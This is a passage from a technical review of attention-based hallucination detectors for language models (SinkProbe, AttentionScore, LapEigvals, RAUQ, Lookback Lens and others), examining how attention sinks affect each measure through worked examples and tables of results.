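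A clean test would exclude the last few tokens and each token's attention to itself. The closest available comparison is with the detector from the earlier paper, which subtracts each token's weight on itself from its sink score. SinkProbe did better in 26 of 28 pairings, so the subtraction appears to remove useful information. But the subtraction also gives the first token, which is the main sink, a score of zero or less, because that token's weight on itself is always 1. The comparison therefore can't show whether the lost information came from self-attention or from the main sink.

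### Value norms and the no-op account

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector in LLaMA3-8B was much shorter than the average for other tokens, as expected of a no-op sink. Binkowski and colleagues report that SinkProbe relies mainly on a different kind of sink, which they call "computationally active". These sinks receive a lot of attention and also have large value norms, so they strongly affect the head's output.

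Their evidence comes from Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open. They measured the length of the attention output vector at tokens important to the probe's predictions, separately for right and wrong answers. The excess length in wrong answers was greatest in the middle layers, where the probe's coefficients were also largest. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that some layers behave differently and that the match does not prove causation.

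The length of an attention output is only an indirect measure of a sink's value norm. A sink affects later tokens through its own value vector, while its attention output combines the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. The two are the same for the first token, which attends only to itself. But if every text begins with the same marker, the causal mask makes that marker's value vector the same in every text, so any difference in value norms between right and wrong answers must come from other tokens.

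Less attention to a no-op sink could even make a head's output longer. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink with a value norm of 0.1 and 0.2 to a word with a value norm of 5. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the word one of length 1.0, so the output has a length of about 1. If the sink's weight falls to 0.6 and the word's rises to 0.4, the output becomes about twice as long.

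The finding is therefore compatible with the no-op account of the first token, but it fits poorly with the idea that wrong answers occur because heads are switched off, which should make the heads' output vectors shorter. The important tokens might instead be broadcast sinks. Checking this would require the sinks' value norms and the rank of the heads' outputs, which Fesser and colleagues used together to identify broadcast sinks in vision transformers. Alternatively, the important tokens might be ordinary tokens with ordinary values that rank highly for the reasons given above.

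### Whether more attention to sinks means more errors

The grounding hypothesis predicts higher sink scores when the model makes little use of its source. A trained probe's predicted risk does not have to rise with sink scores, because the probe can give some heads negative weights. Suppose the regression adds 5 times the score of head A and subtracts 5 times the score of head B. If both scores rise from 0.6 to 0.9, attention to sinks has increased a great deal, but the predicted risk is unchanged. The probe could still be accurate if the gap between the two scores differs between right and wrong answers.

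Binkowski and colleagues allow for coefficients of either sign and explain that a negative one means a higher sink score lowers the predicted risk. They measure a layer's importance by summing the absolute values of its coefficients, which discards the signs, and they do not report how many were positive. Even a full list of signs would need careful interpretation, because when features are correlated, the sign of one depends on which others the regression includes. A simpler test would be to compute the AUROC of the average first-token score without any training, assuming in advance that a higher score means higher risk. SinkProbe's results do not include this test, so they do not establish that more attention to sinks generally goes with more errors.

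Research on models that process images also gives reason to doubt a general rule relating sink strength to hallucination, because a sink's location may matter as much as its strength. *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, by Zhang, Quan and colleagues, links most hallucinations to patterns of attention sinks among the image tokens, but proposes strengthening such sinks in the shallow layers as a remedy.

Binkowski and colleagues similarly distinguish between sinks in the answer and sinks in the prompt for text. They argue that sinks in the answer draw attention toward what the model has already written and are closely associated with hallucination, while sinks in the prompt have no consistent relation to lower risk. SinkProbe discards token positions, so it can pick up this difference only indirectly, because lower-ranked scores tend to come from the answer.

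Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that sink scores are "a correlational signal" that does not by itself establish that sinks cause hallucinations. They suggest testing this by changing how sinks form. Their plain-language summary for the conference website makes a stronger claim, describing a disruption of attention "right before a model hallucinates" and a direct link between such disruptions and falsehoods. SinkProbe computes its features after the answer is complete by averaging attention over the entire text, so they do not show when a change occurred.

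### Test questions without a source

Testing whether SinkProbe detects the proposed shift from the input to prior knowledge requires questions that come with a source the model can use or neglect. Most of the seven datasets, possibly including all five non-mathematics ones, did not provide a source.

For those five, Binkowski and colleagues took their prompt from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a study of what a model's internal vectors reveal about its errors. Its prompts include a context only when the task has one. The TriviaQA prompts have none, so the model must answer from what it learned in training. NQ-Open and TruthfulQA also test knowledge without a passage.

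SQuADv2 is the most important case, because its questions were written about specific passages. The error rates suggest that the models never saw those passages, although Binkowski and colleagues describe their evaluation as covering "passage-grounded reading comprehension". The four models got between 76% and 82% of the SQuADv2 questions wrong, compared with 57% to 75% on NQ-Open, where they were given no passages. With the passage in the prompt, a model could usually have copied the answer. The earlier paper by Binkowski and colleagues, whose methods SinkProbe closely follows, prints four prompt templates for question answering, none with a place for a passage. That paper used one of these templates for all its main experiments, including those on HaluEvalQA. In the SinkProbe study, error rates on HaluEvalQA were also high, at 65% to 74%.

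SinkProbe's list of datasets also labels SQuADv2 "rc.nocontext", but the entries appear to be mixed up, and the label may belong to TriviaQA. The list gives 9,960 questions for SQuADv2 and 7,983 for TriviaQA, while the results add up to 5,928 for SQuADv2 and 9,960 for TriviaQA. The error rates and prompt templates are therefore better evidence of whether the SQuADv2 prompts included context.

In the mathematics datasets, the problem is a kind of source, since the model has to use its numbers. UMWP comes closest to testing grounding. According to *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024), half of its 5,200 problems have no solution or more than one. A model that confidently gives a number for such a problem goes beyond what the text supports. But the "wrong" label also covers arithmetic mistakes in ordinary problems. Models may well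 make more mistakes on unanswerable problems, and because the sink scores include attention within the prompt, the probe might learn to recognize those problems without detecting anything about how the model produced its answer.

The labels are similarly limited because they record only whether an answer is correct. If the reference answer were 1998, the grounded answer "2001" in the Google example would be labeled a hallucination.

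SinkProbe separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA with an AUROC of at least 0.835 for every model. The questions came without a source, so right and wrong answers both depended on what the model learned in training, and the probe cannot have been distinguishing use of a source from reliance on prior knowledge. It may instead detect how familiar the question is. A question about an obscure person may produce a different attention pattern from one about a celebrity, and the model is also more likely to get it wrong. Computing the sink scores from the question alone would show how much of the signal is present before the model starts its answer.

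## Detectors that use the overall shape of attention

SinkProbe keeps only the highest sink scores. Some other detectors measure how much each token attends to itself or how evenly a head spreads its attention, and one tracks how much attention each answer token gives to the token before it. Binkowski and colleagues argue in the SinkProbe paper that several earlier detectors implicitly rely on sinks. The connection is an exact identity for one of these, which uses Laplacian eigenvalues, and looser for the others. The papers differ on whether attention is more concentrated or more scattered when a model is wrong.

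### AttentionScore

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, introduced AttentionScore, the average logarithm of the weight that each token gives to itself. For a layer with H heads and a text of T tokens,

AttentionScore = (sum of log A(i, i) over all tokens and heads) / (H × T)

The formula comes from the determinant, a single number that summarizes a square matrix. The causal mask makes every entry above the diagonal of an attention matrix zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. In the four-token example from the introduction, the tokens' weights on themselves are 1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1. Their logarithms are 0, −2.30, −1.90 and −2.30, and the AttentionScore is the average of these, about −1.63.

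The method needs no training and only one pass over the prompt and response. If the model that wrote the response is unavailable, the attention weights can come from another model run on the same text, but those weights cannot show how the original model used its source. Sriramanan and colleagues tested their detectors on responses with and without a source, and report that they run up to 450 times faster than other methods.

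Strong sinks tend to lower the AttentionScore, because attention that a token gives to a sink is not available for the token itself. But the score does not depend on how a token divides its attention among other tokens, so it can stay the same when a sink weakens. Suppose that in the four-token example, token 3 divides its other 0.85 equally between tokens 1 and 2, and token 4 divides its other 0.9 equally among tokens 1, 2 and 3. The first token's sink score falls from 0.85 to 0.66, but the AttentionScore is still −1.63.

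AttentionScore also depends on text length. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores −3.21 on a 64-token text and −3.88 on a 128-token text.

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of bad answer such scores detect. Llama 3.1-8B read questions and answers written from a template. The questions asked for products of numbers, the years of historical events, or the number of times a word appeared in a list. For the largest numerical errors, AttentionScore had an AUROC of 0.86 on products, 0.75 on years and 0.65 on counting, but only 0.60 on all three together, because the score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. These AUROCs are for whichever layer did best.

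The results for other faults were more extreme. AttentionScore had an AUROC of 0.96 for responses that answered a different question and 0.83 for responses that broke off early. For responses that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers, it was 0.08, meaning that the incoherent response nearly always received the safer score. Length could explain part of this pattern, since the truncated responses were shorter and the repetitive ones longer than normal. Repetition may also matter, because each response restated its question, and when that question matched the prompt, heads could attend to the earlier copy instead of the current token.

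Yeats and colleagues then compared each response with copies in which they had changed only the answer, raising or lowering it by 1, 2 or 5. Scoring a response by how far it stood out from its copies raised the AUROC for the smallest errors, across all subjects, from 0.55 to 0.89. Attention therefore carried information about correctness here, but differences between questions had hidden most of it.

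### Does a wrong answer raise or lower the AttentionScore?

Yeats and colleagues state that hallucinations are associated with higher AttentionScores, and the method diagram in *LLM-Check* also appears to flag responses whose score reaches a threshold. But in the SinkProbe paper, Binkowski and colleagues cite *LLM-Check* as finding that hallucinations have lower scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats weakened self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination.

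The direction of the link between AttentionScore and answer quality may differ between tasks. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, tested AttentionScore on 12 datasets with Llama-3.1 8B. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average answer quality improves when one discards the answers a detector rates as most uncertain. Discarding at random gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AttentionScore's PRR was 0.258 on news summaries but −0.295, worse than random, on medical questions. Reversing the score's sign would probably improve the ranking on the medical questions but worsen it on the summaries.

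Individual heads may also have opposite tendencies, which can cancel out in a plain average but not in a classifier that sees each head separately. In their 2025 paper on Laplacian eigenvalues, Binkowski and colleagues found that AttentionScore, used without training, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59, close to guessing. When they instead gave a classifier each head's average log self-attention, the AUROCs were between 0.69 and 0.85. AttentionScore did better in the later SinkProbe experiments.

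### Laplacian eigenvalues

The same 2025 paper treats each head's attention as a network whose nodes are tokens, and proposes that hallucinations may result from bottlenecks in the flow of information through it. A standard tool for studying such bottlenecks is the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the connections in a network. The detector, LapEigvals, uses

L = D − A

where A is the attention matrix and D is zero except on its diagonal. The diagonal entry of D for token i is exactly that token's sink score.

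The features are the eigenvalues of L. A number λ is an eigenvalue if the determinant of L − λI is zero, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since A has only zeros above its diagonal, so does L − λI, and its determinant is again the product of its diagonal entries:

(L(1, 1) − λ) × (L(2, 2) − λ) × … × (L(T, T) − λ)

This product is zero exactly when λ equals one of the diagonal entries of L. The eigenvalues are therefore those entries:

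eigenvalue for token i = sink score of token i − A(i, i)

For the four-token example, this gives the following values.

| Token | Sink score | Weight on itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.10 | −0.017 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.15 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A token's eigenvalue is positive only if later tokens give it more attention, on average, than it gives itself. For example, a full stop that gives itself 0.1 and has a sink score of 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 0.4. The first token's eigenvalue is never positive, and the last token's is always zero. LapEigvals keeps the k largest eigenvalues of each head, so the last token always ranks at least as high as the first, even when the first is a strong sink. The method is therefore better suited to finding sinks later in the text.

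The derivation also weakens the argument about bottlenecks. A bottleneck depends on the routes by which information can travel, but each eigenvalue depends only on the average attention a token receives and the attention it gives itself, regardless of which later tokens attend to it. In a causal model, these eigenvalues are adjusted sink scores and contain no further information about the network.

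Binkowski and colleagues tested LapEigvals on six question-answering datasets with three models from 2024, using GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' answers with reference answers. They compressed the eigenvalues from all heads to 512 numbers and trained a logistic regression on them. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on three of the datasets. The third row uses the eigenvalues of A, which by the same argument are the tokens' attention weights on themselves.

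| Features | CoQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore, untrained | 0.493 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Average log self-attention of each head | 0.769 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Largest self-attention weights | 0.782 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Largest Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.830 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 model-dataset combinations. Each result comes from one training run and uses the best of five values of k. The last two rows differ in whether the features include sink scores, so the gain on CoQA and TriviaQA suggests that the attention a token receives adds information beyond the attention it gives itself.

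The paper makes no claim about whether the values are higher for right or wrong answers. It tested only for a difference between the two, and on TriviaQA it found one in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, compared with 80% for AttentionScore. With thousands of answers, even very small differences can be statistically significant.

### Entropy and divergence from even attention

The entropy formula that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used for compression can also measure how widely a head spreads its attention, if a token's attention weights replace the shares. With natural logarithms, the entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one token and log T if it is spread evenly over T tokens. For the fourth token in the example, with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.39.

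van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention is from even, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In this case it simplifies to

divergence = log T − entropy

which is 0.45 for the fourth token. Higher values mean more concentrated attention. For each head, van Dijk averaged the divergence over the answer tokens and trained a logistic regression on the results. Across four datasets and three models, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. Both extremes came from GSM8K's math problems, the lowest with Llama-3.2-3B and the highest with Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model.

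SinkProbe left open how much of the signal is present before the model starts its answer, and one of van Dijk's tests gives some evidence on this. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.77 using only the prompt's attention and 0.87 using only the answer's. So much of the signal was present before the answer began, which fits the idea that such detectors partly recognize difficult or unfamiliar questions.

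van Dijk suggests that a model attends diffusely when it lacks reliable knowledge, but also that hallucinations can involve attention concentrated on misleading tokens. The results favor concentration. Divergence tended to be higher for wrong answers, mainly at the extreme high end. Almost three quarters of the words in the top 1% were named entities, and the rest were mostly other content words.

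Extreme values are hard to interpret. The highest possible divergence is log T, which a head reaches by giving all its attention to one token. If that token is the sink, the head may be doing nothing. But the token could also be a name in the question, and the head could be retrieving a fact about it. The maximum also rises with text length, from 4.6 at 100 tokens to 5.3 at 200. On TriviaQA, however, prompt length and answer length alone predicted correctness poorly.

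More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, propose that reasoning errors are associated with unstable attention. At each step of an answer, they average the entropy of the heads in each layer, then take the standard deviation of these averages across layers. They call the result temporal dispersion, although it measures variation across layers at a single step, not across steps.

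Sinks can produce high dispersion without any instability, because entropy can differ between layers even if each layer behaves the same way throughout the answer. For example, if a ten-layer model has two early layers with an entropy of 4 and eight later layers with strong sinks and an entropy of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.4. If the sinks weaken and the entropy of the later layers rises to 1.5, the standard deviation falls to 1.0.

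More and Pawar tested two small Qwen2.5 models on math problems. They compared a classifier that used the models' output probabilities with one that used attention features, including dispersion, average entropy and maximum entropy.

| Benchmark and model | AUROC, output probabilities | AUROC, attention |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.626 | 0.675 |
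| MATH-500, 3 billion parameters | 0.582 | 0.658 |

The largest gain comes from only 254 problems, and the comparison does not isolate the contribution of dispersion. In the 3-billion-parameter model, high maximum entropy predicted failure, which fits the account that links errors to diffuse attention, but average entropy had the opposite sign. The two features are probably correlated, so neither sign is reliable alone.

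### RAUQ and the preceding token

Vazhentsev and colleagues began with an answer in which Llama-3.1 8B said Henry VIII was holding a falcon in a portrait that shows him with gloves and a dagger. In one head of layer 29, most words of the answer gave considerable attention to the token before them, but this attention dropped sharply at "falcon". On TruthfulQA, attention to the preceding token in such heads was also lower on average in wrong answers than in right ones. The difference was much smaller for the token two places back and almost zero beyond that.

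Their detector, RAUQ, combines this weight with the probability the model assigned to each token. In each layer from the middle third of the model, RAUQ selects the head that attends most to the preceding token, on average, over the answer. It then computes a confidence c for each token in turn:

c(1) = p(1)

c(i) = α p(i) + (1 − α) a(i) c(i − 1)

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, a(i) is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and α balances the two terms. For example, if α is 0.2, the token's probability is 0.9 and the preceding token's confidence was 0.8, the new confidence c(i) is 0.76 when a(i) is 0.9 and 0.37 when a(i) is 0.3. RAUQ averages −log c(i) over the answer for each layer and uses the highest average as the uncertainty.

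RAUQ needs no labeled answers and adds less than 1% to the running time. Across four models and three kinds of task, its average AUROC was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity and 0.538 for AttentionScore. The attention weight looks more useful when measured by PRR. On Llama-3.1 8B, PRR averaged 0.413 over 12 datasets with the weight and 0.330 without it.

Changes in attention may not account for the whole gain in this comparison, because any weight below 1 makes longer answers look more uncertain even if attention never changes. Removing the weight is the same as setting a(i) to 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the confidence then stays at 0.9 throughout the answer, whereas with a constant weight of 0.5 it falls towards 0.3 as the answer gets longer. Testing a version with a constant weight would separate this effect from that of changes in attention.

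The evidence for a sudden drop is also limited. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weight on the preceding token with its difference from the average over the previous tokens, the average PRR fell to between 0.36 and 0.37. The level of attention was therefore more useful than a departure from that level. For chat models they set α to 0.9, which leaves the attention term little influence. On two such models, RAUQ's average PRR was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the entropy of the output probabilities alone.

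RAUQ is only indirectly linked to sinks. A head that gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink has at most 0.2 left for the preceding token, but attention lost by the preceding token could equally go to the source passage, and Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report where it goes. Attention to the sink and attention to the preceding token can also change independently. When Li removed most of the attention to the first token in Llama-3-8B, attention to the preceding token hardly changed.

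Vazhentsev and colleagues explain the drop in attention to the preceding token as a shift from "token-level grounding" to general expectations. But the preceding token is usually part of the model's own answer, so attention to it is not evidence of grounding in a source. The lookback ratio compares attention to the context with attention to the generated text, and more attention to the generated text counts as a warning sign. Both interpretations can be right if they describe different attention heads.

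### Averaging attention over the whole input

Hajji and colleagues modified RAUQ to account for the source text. They replaced the weight on the preceding token with the average weight on all input tokens in one version, and on all earlier tokens in another. They also distinguished errors of knowledge from answers unfaithful to the supplied text. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was the best detector of knowledge errors. The new versions of RAUQ were best at detecting unfaithful answers. Both had an AUROC of 0.722 with Qwen2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, compared with 0.709 for the original RAUQ and 0.504 for perplexity.

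Judging by the formulas, this is probably not evidence that attention to the source matters. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so its average weight on 500 input tokens is at most 1/500. The average over all earlier tokens is even less informative. To calculate it, we subtract the token's weight on itself from 1 and divide the result by the number of earlier tokens, so moving attention from the passage to the sink doesn't change it.

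With values this small, the attention term nearly vanishes, and each confidence after the first is close to α p(i). If the first token's confidence is its probability, as in the original RAUQ, the uncertainty of an answer with N tokens is approximately

average of −log p(i) + ((N − 1) / N) × log(1 / α)

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity. The second grows with the length of the answer and, for α = 0.1, is 1.15 for two tokens and 2.19 for twenty. The approximation fails only for very improbable tokens, where the small attention term sets a floor. Hajji and colleagues attribute the nearly identical results of their two versions to low attention values. Answer length could therefore explain much of the advantage over perplexity, especially because they chose α to maximize the AUROC on the same benchmarks.

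### Can attention be both diffuse and concentrated?

The table compares what each paper reports about wrong answers and whether the first token enters the calculation.

| Measure | Wrong answers have | First token |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | Higher or lower scores, depending on the paper | Included, but always adds zero |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | No stated direction | Included, but never positive |
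| Divergence from even attention | More concentrated attention, mainly at the extreme | Included |
| Attention entropy | Higher maximum, lower average | Included |
| RAUQ | Less attention to the preceding token | Not used directly |

Neither paper on entropy or divergence excludes the first token, and this makes both the "diffuse" and the "concentrated" account ambiguous. Let a now be a head's weight on the sink, and let R be the entropy of its other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. The total entropy is

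entropy = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) + (1 − a) R

The first two terms depend only on the sink's weight, which also determines how much R counts. The following values are for a head that attends to a sink and 99 other tokens.

| Weight on the sink | Rest of the attention | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Spread evenly | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | Spread evenly | 2.99 |
| 0.9 | All on one token | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | All on one token | 0.33 |

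In the first row, attention is concentrated overall but completely diffuse over everything except the sink, so the two accounts are compatible. When a model loses its grounding in the source, a head could shift attention to the sink and spread the rest more evenly, which would lower its total entropy while raising R. The published measurements do not show whether this happens, because they combine the two quantities. The papers' findings could also conflict because they used different models, tasks and ways of summarizing the heads.

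The last two rows matter most for grounding. Suppose the one token other than the sink is the year in the Google passage. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the year and 0.1 on the sink has the same entropy as a head that does the reverse, so entropy alone cannot distinguish a head that attends mostly to the source from one that attends mostly to the sink. Reporting the weight on the sink, the weight on the passage and R separately would distinguish them.

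## Tests in which the model is given a source

A head that attends mostly to the source can have the same entropy as one that attends mostly to the sink. Some detectors avoid this problem by measuring how much attention goes to the supplied text. Researchers have tested these detectors on answers labeled by whether the source supports them. These labels are closer to a measure of grounding than labels based on reference answers, which were used for SinkProbe. However, most of these detectors count attention to a sink in the prompt as attention to the source.

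### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed that a model is more likely to write something unsupported when it attends to its own recent words instead of the source. Their lookback ratio compares the two in each head. If the prompt, including the source, has N tokens and the model is about to write answer token t, then

context average = (total weight on the N prompt tokens) / N

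answer average = (total weight on the t − 1 answer tokens so far) / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = context average / (context average + answer average)

Because the formula uses averages, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 0.5 regardless of the length of the prompt or the answer.

The formula leaves the ratio undefined for the first answer token, which has no answer tokens before it. *LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring language models, sets the answer average to zero in this case, so the ratio for that token is always 1. If a model answers the question about Google with the single token "1998", the ratio is 1 in every head, whether the head attended to the passage or to the sink.

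### A sink in the prompt counts as context

The sink also affects the ratio for later tokens. In the four-token example from the introduction, let tokens 1 and 2 be the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 the answer. Token 4 attends to the four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the context average is 0.4, the answer average is 0.1, and the lookback ratio is 0.8. The head appears to rely on its source. If the first token is left out of the context average, both averages are 0.1 and the ratio is 0.5.

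If the head instead gave 0.1 to the sink and 0.7 to token 2, the ratio would still be 0.8. Moving attention between the sink and the passage never changes the ratio, because both belong to the prompt, while moving attention from the answer to the sink raises it. So if a model loses its grounding in the way the hypothesis describes, the lookback ratio of the affected heads will stay the same or rise.

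The sink can still inflate the ratio when the prompt is long. Suppose a prompt has 698 tokens, the average length of a source in RAGTruth, and the model has written 20 answer tokens. A head that gives 0.7 of its attention to the sink, 0.2 to the rest of the prompt and 0.1 to the answer has a ratio of 0.21 if the sink is counted and 0.05 if it is not.

### What Lookback Lens found

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of each response, and its judgments matched human ones in 97% of a small sample of summaries. A logistic regression used a text span's average lookback ratio in each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to predict whether the span was supported.

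When the spans matched GPT-4o's markings, the lookback ratio had an AUROC of 0.912 on questions and 0.888 on summaries. A classifier that used the model's hidden states, the internal vectors of its tokens, scored 0.914 and 0.833. On fixed windows of eight tokens, which are more realistic, the hidden-state classifier did much better on the task it was trained on, scoring 0.973 and 0.952 compared with 0.871 and 0.853 for the lookback ratio. In 2024, the lookback ratio was therefore competitive with more elaborate methods while using far fewer inputs, but it was not consistently better.

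More attention to the prompt also did not always predict a better-supported answer. A higher ratio predicted supported text for some heads, which had positive coefficients, and unsupported text for others, which had negative ones. When Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on questions and tested it on summaries, the AUROC was 0.853 with all heads, 0.754 with only the 100 most positive and 0.744 with only the 100 most negative. They suggest that the negative heads may keep an answer consistent with what the model has already written.

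The source in this study always contained the correct facts, so a supported answer was normally also correct. The study therefore cannot show whether the classifier responds to support or to correctness. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to suspect correctness in *From Signals to Transfer*. They trained probes on 19 kinds of internal feature and seven datasets, including TriviaQA and PopQA, which test factual knowledge. The probes were trained to predict whether the answer was correct, and the lookback ratio was among the consistently strong features in every model. Because the ratio works this well on questions of factual knowledge, it is not a specific measure of grounding.

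### Topological divergence and copying heads

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) treat each attention head as a network in which the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. They find the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. This total length is the topological divergence, and a larger value should mean that the answer is less closely tied to the prompt.

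In the four-token example, token 3 gives the first token 0.8 of its attention and token 4 gives it 0.7. The shortest links therefore run from each answer token to the first token, with lengths of 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.25 per answer token. Without the first token, the shortest links run from token 4 to token 2 and from token 3 to token 4, each with a length of 0.9. So with this measure, too, attention to a sink can look like a close connection to the source.

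Bazarova and colleagues use a small labeled set to choose up to ten heads in which unsupported answers have the largest excess divergence, then average the divergence over those heads. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD and 0.89 on CoQA, two reading-comprehension datasets, and 0.76 on longer answers from RAGTruth. The AUROC was 0.60 and 0.66 on two sets of summaries. The method works best when answers are short and mostly taken directly from the passage.

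Many of the chosen heads were also among the model's strongest copying, or induction, heads. The chosen heads often attended strongly to the first token in unsupported answers and less in supported ones. One would expect this pattern if a head that normally retrieves from the source attends to its sink instead when it finds no match. This is more direct evidence for the grounding hypothesis than SinkProbe provides, but Bazarova and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an example and do not report the size of the difference.

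Attention to the first token shortens the links, which should make an answer look supported, but this finding can still hold if copying concentrates attention even more. The divergence is at most the total length of the links from each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most. If a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a matching word in the passage for a supported answer, and 0.7 to the sink for an unsupported one, the links are 0.05 and 0.3 long, so the unsupported answer correctly has the higher divergence. With 0.98 on the sink, the order would be reversed. Reporting the weight on the first token separately would show how often each case occurs.

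Copying heads can be found without labeled hallucinations, so Bazarova and colleagues also tried averaging the divergence over just the four strongest. On CoQA, the AUROC was 0.89 with Llama-2-7B and 0.77 with Mistral-7B, but on RAGTruth it was only 0.62 and 0.66, respectively.

### Errors of knowledge and errors against the source

If attention statistics track grounding specifically, they should be better at detecting answers that conflict with a source than answers that are wrong because the model lacks a fact. Hajji and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. For missing knowledge, they used questions based on Wikipedia and questions about things that do not exist. For conflicts with a source, they used questions the passage does not answer, passages that contradict themselves, and passages that contradict real-world facts.

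Semantic entropy was best at detecting errors of knowledge, while the modified versions of RAUQ were best at detecting errors in using the source. On the self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.469 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model can misread a passage the same way every time, so its sampled answers may agree even when they are wrong. The contrast disappeared when all the datasets were pooled, with semantic entropy reaching an AUROC of 0.772 for the same model, compared with 0.784 for both perplexity and the original RAUQ.

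This is good evidence that researchers should test detectors separately on the two kinds of error, but weaker evidence about attention, because attention has little influence on the modified RAUQ's scores. Differences between datasets also make the results harder to interpret. Mistral-7B's uncertainty scores were higher on questions the passage did not answer than on answerable ones, and higher still on questions about nonexistent things. Among the unanswerable questions alone, the scores separated good responses from bad ones less well.

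The passages that contradict real-world facts are most like the Google example. A detector of wrong answers and a detector of lost grounding should give opposite results on them. The main comparison by Hajji and colleagues pools these passages with the other two kinds, which hides that difference.

### Transcribing speech

Speech recognition is a cleaner test, because a transcript is correct only if it matches the recording, and a model cannot get the speaker's words from its training. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov studied two audio-input models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026). They labeled a transcript as hallucinated when its word errors and its difference in meaning from a reference transcript together exceeded a threshold. On examples checked by hand, 98% of the transcripts this rule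 flagged were real hallucinations, but it found only 44% of all hallucinations.

Their main feature, AudioRatio, adapts the lookback ratio:

AudioRatio = (total weight on audio) / (total weight on audio + total weight on the transcript so far)

The ratio ignores attention to the text of the instructions, so a sink there does not count as attention to the recording, but an early audio token that acts as a sink still does. The ratio also depends on length because it uses total attention instead of average attention. With 500 audio tokens and evenly spread attention, it falls from 0.98 after 10 transcript tokens to 0.83 after 100.

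An example from Voxtral shows why it matters where in the recording attention falls. During a correct transcription, one head's attention moved steadily through the audio as the model wrote. During a hallucination, its attention returned to the start of the audio instead of moving to the text. This resembles attention returning to a sink, but AudioRatio would still count it as attention to the source. Waldendorf and colleagues therefore added two entropy measures and a measure of how similar a head's attention to the audio is from one step to the next.

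They trained logistic regressions on 40,000 recordings of European Parliament speeches from VoxPopuli and tested them on other VoxPopuli recordings and on telephone calls from CALLHOME. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are hallucinated and recall is the share of hallucinated transcripts that are flagged. Guessing gives an area roughly equal to the hallucination rate, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

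| Model and test set | Hallucination rate | AudioRatio | All four attention measures | Best score from output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-3B, VoxPopuli | 1–6%, by language | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, VoxPopuli | 1–6%, by language | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Voxtral-3B, CALLHOME | 15.8% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, CALLHOME | 20.6% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Attention clearly did better on VoxPopuli but lost its advantage on the CALLHOME phone calls. With all four measures, the Qwen detector flagged 76% of the CALLHOME transcripts as hallucinated. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute this mainly to a decision threshold that no longer suited the new recordings, and note that noisy speech makes output probabilities more informative. Using fewer features helped. With 99 features chosen because they were consistently useful in training, the Voxtral detector scored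 0.64 on CALLHOME, slightly ahead of the output probabilities.

### How each measure treats a sink in the prompt

The measures covered so far respond differently when a head's attention shifts from the source to a sink elsewhere in the prompt. All-head sink values, in the last row, are the closest to SinkProbe.

| Measure | The sink counts as | Effect of moving attention from source to sink |
|---|---|---|
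| Lookback ratio | Context | None |
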